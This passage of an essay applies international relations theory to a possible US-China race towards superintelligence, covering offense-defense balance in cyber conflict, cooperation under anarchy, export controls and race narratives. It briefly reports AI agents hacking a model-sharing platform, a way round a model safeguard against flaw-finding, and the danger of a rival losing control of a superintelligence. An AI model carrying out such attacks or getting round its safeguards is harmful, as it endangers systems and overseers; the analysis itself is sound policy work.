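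On this model, better AI tools would at first push cyber competition towards the doubly dangerous box and later towards the safer one beside it. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, whereas companies constantly release new code. It also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but somebody still has to write a repair and users have to install it. If both sides use similar tools, though, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe showed would help the defender. They concluded that the short-term effect of automation was ambiguous.

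When they wrote, human testers still consistently found flaws that automated tools missed. AI has since become much better at this work. Rendall and colleagues cite an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that AI can carry out real attacks, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, since that also depends on how many flaws defenders find with AI and how fast they fix them.

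Software flaws also make a crisis more dangerous. A state that has secretly found a way into its rival's networks may lose that access at the next software update, so it has a reason to use it early. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

Other military uses of AI may develop differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders benefit from higher investment on both sides only if they can eventually cover every point of attack. Swarms of defensive drones hovering around a target may be able to do this, but missile interceptors seem unlikely to, because they get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, and each missile that gets through has a 50 percent chance of hitting the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors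 would score one hit on average, but a hundred against a hundred would score ten, so the attacker benefits whenever both sides increase their numbers equally.

Whether offense or defense has the advantage varies from one use of AI to another, but the difficulty of telling them apart varies less. A general model that is good at writing software is likely to be good at finding flaws in it too, and a state cannot train a model for one skill without giving it some of the other. This makes frontier AI a hard case for defensive realists. Where offense has the advantage and cannot be distinguished from defense, they would agree with Mearsheimer that peaceful states will behave much like aggressors. But they would attribute this to the state of technology and information, which governments can sometimes change.

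### Hard to measure, easy to misjudge

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has. They were replying to critics who had long complained that nobody can measure it. Planners can use this definition, since armed forces already make estimates of this kind when they work out how a campaign might go.

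Garfinkel and Dafoe found that a single ratio is not enough, because it changes as both sides spend more. AI adds another difficulty. In their software model, a defender's position depends on the share of flaws it has found, which it cannot know because nobody knows how many remain. A government could therefore move into the safer world without being able to tell.

Leaders have also badly misjudged the balance in both directions. Before 1914 they overestimated the advantage of attacking. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to remain dominant, so they worried too little about German rearmament. Jervis treats the first mistake as evidence for his theory, since the leaders acted on what they believed. That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory less reassuring. If governments act on their beliefs, they might race because they think AI favours attackers, even if it favours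 defenders.

Greedy states are a more serious problem, because no amount of reassurance will satisfy them. A state that wants to expand may race where a peaceful state would stop. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer do not expect behaviour to reveal which states are greedy. Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that they see signalling as doomed because aggressors have good reason to conceal what they want. Jervis also conceded that an aggressive government can replace a peaceful one. Defensive realists can reply that a strong defence also helps against greedy states, since it protects a country whatever its rival wants. This works only where defence has the advantage, so it does not help much with the most dangerous uses of AI.

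### Moving AI towards a safer world

If racing depends on conditions, governments can try to improve them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly called for faster progress on technologies that favour defence, including cybersecurity and protection against pandemics.

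In the software model, if both sides find five of ten flaws, the attacker is left with an average of 2.5 it can use. If defenders get better tools first and find eight before the attacker has found five, that average falls to one. Defenders also need to repair flaws faster than programmers create them, so money for maintaining old software may matter as much as better AI.

Chinese and American organisations run many of the same open-source programs, so a repair that an American company publishes also protects Chinese users. This is close to the opposite of a security dilemma. Intelligence agencies have a reason to oppose publishing repairs, though, since each one may close a route into a rival's systems.

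Changing the row would be harder, because it would require forms of AI that outsiders could recognise as defensive, such as systems that repair a country's own networks and cannot attack anyone else's. A general model can both defend and attack, and it is hard to verify that a government uses it for only one purpose. Some costly signals might work without that verification, but a government cannot easily give up "offensive" AI when no separate offensive AI exists.

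Progress towards the safer column might also make matters worse for a time. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which a strong defensive advantage is best for states and an intermediate offensive advantage is worst. When attack is very easy, wars are frequent but short, and they use relatively few resources. In the middle, states have to arm heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that happen are large. The software model is also at its worst in the middle, because attackers have the most flaws to exploit when both sides have found half of them. A government that equips its defenders only halfway could therefore leave them in the worst position.

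## The liberal case that rivals can cooperate

Realists of both kinds treat each state as a single player whose rivals largely decide what it has to do. Liberals (the term here is unrelated to party politics) agree that no world government exists but think realists leave out much of what governments respond to. Some liberals study the rules that let rivals deal with each other repeatedly, while others study trade or domestic politics.

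### Repeated dealings and institutions

A prisoner's dilemma played once gives neither side a reason to cooperate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied what happens when the same players keep meeting, and he described his experiments in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He asked game theorists for computer programs that would play the game against one another for 200 moves. The shortest program, Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, won. It cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for Tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won the first.

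With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table above, restraint can leave a state better off over repeated rounds. Two states that both restrain for ten rounds get 30 each. If one cheats in the first round, it gets 4 for that round. Its rival then stops restraining, so the cheater gets 2 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 22.

Axelrod's best real-life example is the Western Front in the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for weeks often shelled at predictable hours and left each other's ration parties alone. They had no treaty and no reason to like each other, but each side held back because the other could retaliate the next day. The arrangement broke down when commanders ordered regular raids.

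Kenneth Oye, who edited *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), added that cooperation is easier with fewer players, because cheating is easier to notice and punish between two than among fifty. AI meets this condition, since only two states are near the frontier. Oye also suggested that rivals can split one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither risks much at any step. For example, two governments could cap training runs for six months, then decide whether to renew based on what happened.

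States can retaliate only against cheating they notice, and institutions can help them notice it. Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), compared governments to people buying used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a low price, so owners of good cars keep them, and both sides miss sales that would have suited them. Governments that cannot tell honest partners from cheats also turn down deals that would have helped them. Keohane thought institutions could fix much of this without any power to enforce their rules. They define what counts as cheating, collect information about who is doing it, and link separate issues together. A government that broke an AI agreement might then lose a trade concession, and other governments would be less willing to sign agreements with it.

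### Interdependence and its use as a weapon

The second liberal argument is that states which depend on each other have more to lose from a fight. Advanced chips are a good example. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, on machines that the Dutch company ASML builds with German mirrors. Much of the memory comes from South Korea, and China refines most of the rare earths used in magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking equipment. A war over Taiwan would cut off every AI company that buys chips there, whichever side won.

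Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war, so economic dependence does not guarantee peace. Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that the effect of trade on peace depends on whether a state expects the trade to continue. In 1941 Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. When Washington cut off the supply, Japan's dependence became a reason to attack before its reserves ran out.

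*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known reply to the liberal argument. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch others or cut them off. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Something similar has happened with chips, as the United States has restricted exports to China and China has restricted exports of rare earths.

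These measures also weaken the restraint that liberals hoped for. China loses less from a shutdown of Taiwan's factories if it cannot buy their best chips, and it has a strong reason to build its own. Rendall and colleagues see Taiwan mainly as a danger, since an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. But hubs could also support an agreement. The governments that control the chip supply chain could enforce a limit on AI by refusing chips to anyone who broke it, as long as nobody could make the chips alone.

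### What voters, firms and legislators want

Andrew Moravcsik went further in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), arguing that every government represents some part of its society, and that what those people want determines what the state wants. On this view, the payoffs to a state depend on the preferences of voters, companies, officials and soldiers, so they can change even if the rival does not. Waltz would expect a new government in Washington to feel much the same pressure as the old one, whereas Moravcsik would first ask which groups had put it in office.

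The United States in late 2026 is a fair test, because public support for AI safeguards is now well ahead of policy. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited polls in which 91 percent wanted safeguards, 74 percent distrusted the heads of AI companies and 73 percent feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026). Sanders chose those figures to support his own bill. More importantly, people can want safeguards and still not want China to take the lead.

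Local votes give a better idea of what people will act on. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, but refusing a data centre for those reasons slows the growth of compute just as refusing one for fear of superintelligence does.

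AI companies have also called for restraint. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Some of their employees had called for a slowdown in July, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt training or releases, and to stop companies using a new model to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) also reports the main objection. The White House adviser David Sacks called this "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the cost of such rules and small ones can't. He may be right about who would gain, but Moravcsik's theory does not require pure motives, since a company that wants limits for selfish reasons still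 changes the demands its government hears.

In Congress, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023. During the pause, companies could not train or modify such systems, and some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. But the domestic pause would not wait for those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some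 people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

If Congress passed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, it would be strong evidence that a state can choose restraint. In September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered this very unlikely in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The Democrats then won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda on the first day, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* judged that the result had made safety legislation more likely.

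Trump can still veto such a law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. His executive order on AI rules out mandatory licensing of new models. By the end of November Congress had passed no new limits. The AI measures closest to passing were tighter controls on chip exports, which legislators were trying to attach to a defence bill. Amodei supports those controls as well. Congress, lobbied by his company, may therefore end up both slowing American AI and trying to hold China back.

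This is weaker support for Moravcsik than it appears. American companies clearly can turn against a fast pace within months, even though China has not changed its behaviour to reassure them. But policy has barely changed, and the realist argument about China has kept it in place. A defender of Moravcsik can say that the government represents other people, such as investors and China hawks. That may be true, but a theory that can explain either a race or a pause by pointing to different groups of Americans does not predict much until somebody says in advance which group will win. American voters can also change only American preferences, and the Chinese public has far fewer ways to change its own government's.

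### Political upheaval as an opening for arms control

Domestic politics can also affect a rival's willingness to negotiate. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political volatility at home, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes arms control more likely, even though it leaves negotiators less sure who will be in charge next year. Vaynman reasons that a state certain its rival will cheat never signs an agreement, so some doubt can make one possible.

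Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to a state if its rival keeps to it, but the state loses 6 if the rival cheats in secret. Monitoring would reveal cheating early and cut that loss to 2, but the state would lose 0.5 in money and exposed secrets. Refusing to sign is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Agreement without monitoring | Agreement with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
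| 20% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −5.0 | −1.9 |

When its estimate is 90 percent, the state refuses any deal. If upheaval in the rival's capital lowers the estimate to 50 percent, a deal becomes worthwhile, but only with monitoring. Vaynman calls this path risking. The other path, hedging, starts at the top of the table, with two states that trust each other and rely on informal understandings because the burden of monitoring outweighs its benefits. When one of them becomes a little less predictable, they write the understanding down and add light monitoring, such as reporting their own activities.

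Vaynman's main case of risking is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. That September, Reagan's officials argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 midterms. Neither side trusted the other, and the treaty they signed in December included on-site inspections. Vaynman classes the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel as a risk after a war. It followed food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel. The example of a hedge is the Lahore Declaration of 1999, in which India and Pakistan agreed to give notice of missile tests. Vaynman also discusses a bargain between very unequal rivals, the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which followed the election of a new Iranian president.

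In the book, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Vaynman (2014) analysed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that both leadership changes and unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes.

These results concern whether states sign agreements and don't show that the agreements will last. Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir within months of Lahore, and the two countries fought there that summer. Volatility can also end agreements. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and the missile treaty in 2019, under a president who had negotiated neither.

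The midterms could make Beijing less sure what Washington will do. But the two governments start near the bottom of the table, where each expects the other to cheat, so Vaynman's theory implies that they would need intrusive monitoring. For AI, such monitoring may carry serious security risks. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, worried in 1988 that Soviet inspectors might learn things that would harm American security, and an inspector in a data centre could learn a great deal about how a rival builds its models. Kreps and colleagues doubt that traditional arms control suits AGI at all. They propose new arrangements such as an "AI cartel", which would separate military uses from civilian ones.

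### Limits on those who control superintelligence

Even a government that wanted peace would frighten its rivals if one person could turn its superintelligence against them. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh address this problem in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), an essay on superintelligence, public safety and republican constitutionalism, where "republican" refers to governments that divide power. Rendall and colleagues quote their remark that a superintelligence would have the powers people have "traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Deudney and Singh therefore think the old constitutional question of how to restrain rulers is urgent again, on a much larger scale.

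The underlying theory comes from Deudney's earlier book *Bounding Power*, which argues that people are unsafe both when nobody restrains their neighbours and when nobody restrains their rulers, and that republics were invented to avoid both dangers. His favourite example is the American union before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight each other but kept their own militias so that no central government could easily dominate them. Applied to superintelligence, the theory implies that no president, general or chief executive should be able to direct such a system alone, and that courts, legislators and independent inspectors would all need some power to stop it.

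Limits like these might also ease the commitment problem that Fearon described. A leader's promise not to use superintelligence for conquest is more believable if the law gives other people the power to refuse. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, so a democracy that concentrates control of AI gives up its own advantage.

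This would probably not reassure a rival much. Beijing would have to believe that American checks would hold in a crisis, when presidents usually gain power, and China has no comparable checks to offer in return. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup also applies. The first people to control a superintelligence might get around the institutions meant to restrain them, so constitutional limits would have to be in place before anyone had such a system.

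### The realist objection and the one-time prize

Realists doubt that institutions do much on their own. Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that strong states write the rules to suit themselves and follow them only while the rules serve their interests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fits this well. It gave Britain and the United States five tons of battleships each for every three tons Japan was allowed. Japan accepted this when it was weaker, then gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. Keohane answers that rules can outlast the power behind them. The United States wrote most of the trade and monetary rules after 1945, and much of that cooperation survived when American dominance declined in the 1970s. Vaynman deliberately leaves this dispute aside. In her book, she starts from the premise that restraint can benefit both sides and asks when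 states manage to agree on it.

Keohane's answer works well for trade, where a country cheated this year can retaliate next year. Superintelligence might be different. Suppose the state that cheats in the first round wins a decisive advantage, so that its rival can never retaliate. The cheat then collects 4 in each of the ten rounds, for a total of 40, while mutual restraint would have given it 30. Its rival gets 1 each round. Tit for Tat can't prevent this because it relies on retaliation. A lost reputation or a cancelled trade deal won't matter much either to a state that can impose its will on everyone.

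Whether the objection succeeds depends on how quickly a rival can notice and respond. If a secret project needs a year to reach a decisive advantage and the rival discovers it after two months, the rival has ten months to retaliate or catch up, so the game has another round. If the project needs only six weeks, it may finish before the rival discovers it, leaving no next round. Automated AI research makes cooperation harder because it gives a state that falls behind less time to recover. Cooperation would therefore be easiest to start while superintelligence still seems some way off, and hardest to sustain just before anyone reached it.

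The objection is much weaker against cooperation that gives nobody a reason to cheat. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence. A country that learns how to control such a system therefore gains by telling its rivals, and does not need to punish them if they tell it nothing in return.

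## Whether the United States and China are racing

Realists and liberals argue about whether rivals can stop racing, and they usually take it for granted that a race exists. Constructivists, from another school of international relations, are more interested in how states come to see each other as rivals. The title of Alexander Wendt's 1992 article, *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*, became the school's slogan.

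Wendt argued that anarchy alone does not determine which states a state fears. During the Cold War, Americans worried about Soviet missiles but not British ones, though British missiles could also have destroyed American cities. He imagined two actors who meet with no history between them. One makes a gesture, the other guesses what it meant and responds, and the first treats the response as evidence of the other's character. If the early guesses are suspicious, both start to arm, and after enough rounds each faces the enemy it expected. Mearsheimer would reply that a state should be suspicious from the start because it may not survive a wrong guess, but for Wendt, following that advice helps produce enemies.

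Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to build superintelligence, so they cut off its supply of chips and talk about dominance. This gives Chinese officials, who had thought of AI mainly as a way to raise productivity, a reason to reconsider, and a few years later China is racing to build superintelligence.

### Who tells the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this judgement and largely share it. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny that the two countries compete. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese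 AGI to justify it.

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how companies promoted the idea of a race, and one of them summarized its findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese firms pull ahead. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill on AI safety testing would help China take the lead.

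When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Google wrote in its submission that policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition".

A company that profits from the claim that the United States and China are racing may still be right. The bigger problem is that companies have used the claim to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports so that China cannot catch up, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling chips abroad. If the claim supports both positions, a listener can't learn much from it about what China is doing.

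The companies had some basis for the story, though. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and that plan is what first alarmed many Americans. Several of the people behind the October 2022 chip controls came from research centres rather than AI firms, and some had worried about AGI for years. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more weight on officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. But the Chinese plan was about leadership in AI generally, and the idea of a race for superintelligence came mostly from the United States.

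By September 2026, the argument that the United States is in a race with China no longer depended on the AI companies that had helped to spread it. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that after the companies' leaders asked for a slower pace, Trump called Nvidia's chief executive, said that the United States must beat China and dismissed the safety fears as a "hoax". Companies that want to slow down now have to answer the race argument.

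### The missile gap

Americans have raced against an imaginary lead before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that one Soviet factory had produced 250 missiles in a year. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles before the United States had more than a few dozen, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Leading experts believed they "were again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent", according to Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the think tank RAND, who is quoted in an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

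In 1961, when the United States had about forty intercontinental missiles, American satellite photographs showed only a handful of Soviet ones. Ellsberg later put the Soviet number at four.

The Kennedy administration still went ahead with a force that grew to about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. His successors then built the large force that eventually overtook the American one. Both countries would probably have built some of these missiles anyway, but the Americans' mistaken belief that they were behind helped to bring about the race.

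The missile gap is an imperfect parallel for AI. It was a mistake about how many weapons a rival had, and a satellite could settle it. China certainly has AI systems, but what its government wants them for is disputed, and a photograph of a data centre won't show that. Khrushchev also exaggerated his strength, whereas a Chinese government that wanted superintelligence might prefer to look uninterested, to avoid tighter controls. Public statements are therefore weak evidence either way, and conduct is a better guide.

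### What the United States has done

A commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan-style AGI programme was the clearest official endorsement of a race to AGI. The Manhattan Project put scientists, factories and money under a single military command, which no American government has done with AI. Private companies own the leading models and compete with one another for staff and customers.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". But most of its measures are meant to spread adoption, for example by removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and getting other countries to use American technology. White House adviser David Sacks, quoted in Transformer, defined winning as the world running on American technology rather than Chinese. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful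 distraction.

Export controls look more like part of a race to AGI, at least in their origins. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, and as its officials grew more worried about AGI, slowing China down became central to their policy. Trump kept many of the restrictions, but in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see this "selective, conditional approval" as a compromise by a government that wants neither to lose the Chinese market nor to give China a steady supply of computing power. Rendall and colleagues cite the loosening as a sign that the United States is not racing consistently either. A government convinced that superintelligence would soon be decisive would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it.

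On 12 June 2026 the government extended its restrictions from chips to models, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic then switched them off for everyone. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round a safeguard meant to stop people using Fable 5 to find software flaws. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

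The order fits the idea of a race only partly. It resembles the secrecy around early nuclear research more than any previous American measure on AI did, which somewhat weakens Rendall and colleagues' observation that such secrecy is missing. But it applied to allies too, and in practice it took the country's best public model away from Americans for more than two weeks. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist because the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A state sprinting towards superintelligence would have strong reasons not to treat one of its leading developers this way.

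The armed forces come closer to racing. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy, in which he judged moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment. This is the rush to field AI that Scharre worried about, rather than a race to AGI.

### What China has done

China's current five-year plan, published in March 2026, includes a cautious promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", so it may refer to a broadly useful technology rather than a machine that matches human minds. Transformer points out that the government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The programme resembles the Internet+ programme of 2015 and is meant to spread AI through industry, raise growth and help the country cope with an ageing population.

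Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, says the Chinese government expects to catch up even if the United States reaches AGI first, as Chinese firms did in smartphones and electric cars. The Russian technology site iXBT, which reported Chan's view in September 2026, also quoted the Hong Kong computer scientist Yang Qiang, who made the same point using the internet as his example. If Chinese leaders think this way, they are behaving like the states in Waltz's theory, which copy what works for the strongest and can safely do so a little late.

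Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan to go beyond AGI to superintelligence. Their funding has not matched those aims. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of the Transformer article, including from its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world.

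The best evidence that China is racing seems to be its response to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slower pace either.

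But Amodei's offer to China was unequal. He wanted cooperation on pacing while keeping restrictions on chips so that democracies would maintain their lead. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing saw the proposal as an attempt to lock in the American advantage. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes his description of AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for China. Grieco's theory of relative gains predicts that China would refuse such terms. How it would respond to an equal offer is still unknown.

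The day after his first reply, Guo also said that China took AI's risks seriously and wanted stronger safeguards to keep it from "getting out of control", and he pointed to a new edition of the national AI safety framework (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). The framework covers autonomous AI agents and systems that might improve themselves. Gabriel Wagner, of the consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, the Greek site Enikos reported. The minister of state security published his own list of six risks that weekend. Rao (2026) notes in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one of them was the threat to China's political system, a fear that gives the government a motive for keeping AI under control, whatever it thinks of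 Amodei.

### The gap in models and money

The American lead in published models has shrunk. In August 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) put China about a year behind on public benchmarks. By 2026, a former US defence and intelligence official told The Cipher Brief that the gap was three months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed world-class results on several tests. An Associated Press report from September, in Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), describes Chinese models as often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

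These comparisons probably understate the lead, because they leave out models that American companies keep to themselves or give to a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

The gap in investment is much wider. Goldman Sachs has projected that American cloud companies will invest roughly $1 trillion in 2027, about eight times as much as their Chinese counterparts. The United States also has far more data centres. As of July 2026, counts ranged from about 4,500 to 5,400 in the United States and from about 370 to 450 in China. These counts are a crude measure, since one large site can hold more chips than a hundred small ones.

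China's low spending could mean either that it does not want to race or that it can't. This weakens the case Ó hÉigeartaigh's supporters can make that China would be spending far more if it were racing. American controls limit the number of advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain. Chinese developers responded with models that need less computing power and with chips that comply with the rules. A country racing under those limits might do the same.

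Chinese companies may be keeping up partly by copying American models. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry had already rejected a similar accusation about Kimi K3, arguing that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. If the accusation is right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, which would weaken Amodei's January case against stopping. The effect might take months to show, because Chinese companies could keep distilling existing American models and improving through their own research.

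### Not racing yet, but provokable

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the belief that there is a race spreads. The first claim is reasonably well supported. Transformer found no concerted effort to bring China's computing power under central control, which a state-led sprint would need and which would be hard to hide. Leading Chinese companies also publish many of their models for anyone to download. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Chinese AI research showed no comparable silence in 2026, although *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a report that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United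 States.

Some analysts think the US and Chinese governments are already racing. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. The Austrian institute oiip describes AI as a first-past-the-post contest for the two countries because the best models, computing power and talent are so important to global hegemony. These stakes give both governments a reason to race, but they are not evidence that Chinese leaders have accepted that reason.

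The second part of the claim, that China could be provoked, depends on how the provocation would work. Werner described a loop that would start if Chinese leaders believed American companies' assertion that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else for good. They would then either try desperately to catch up or try to stop American development, perhaps by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan, and Americans would take either response as proof that they had been right.

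Something like this has already happened with chips. After the American restrictions, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in May 2024 it created a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. The consultancy Rhodium Group describes a snowball effect, in which a cornered China looks for new ways to put pressure on the United States. But the 2024 fund was the third of its kind in a decade, so China was trying to make its own chips well before the 2022 controls. American pressure probably sped up a policy that already existed. There is less evidence that it has affected Chinese plans for superintelligence. The race story may also be doing less visible harm. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of the American Action Plan made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China.

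A more serious objection to blaming the story is that American success may provoke China more than American talk does. Stalin had a small atomic programme during the Second World War, and he made it a top priority within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. No change in American language would have prevented that. If AI systems begin to give the United States obvious military advantages, Chinese leaders will notice whether or not anyone in Washington calls it a race. More careful language can remove one cause of a race, and it probably matters most while the advantages are still hypothetical.

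### How to tell a race from ordinary competition

Two countries can both spend heavily on AI because it is profitable, without reacting to each other at all. Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who studied the causes of war, offered a way to think about the difference. He treated each country's arms spending as partly a matter of its own motives and partly a reaction to its rival's spending. In a simplified version, the levels *x* and *y* at which countries A and B settle are

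*x* = *a* + *ky*

*y* = *b* + *kx*

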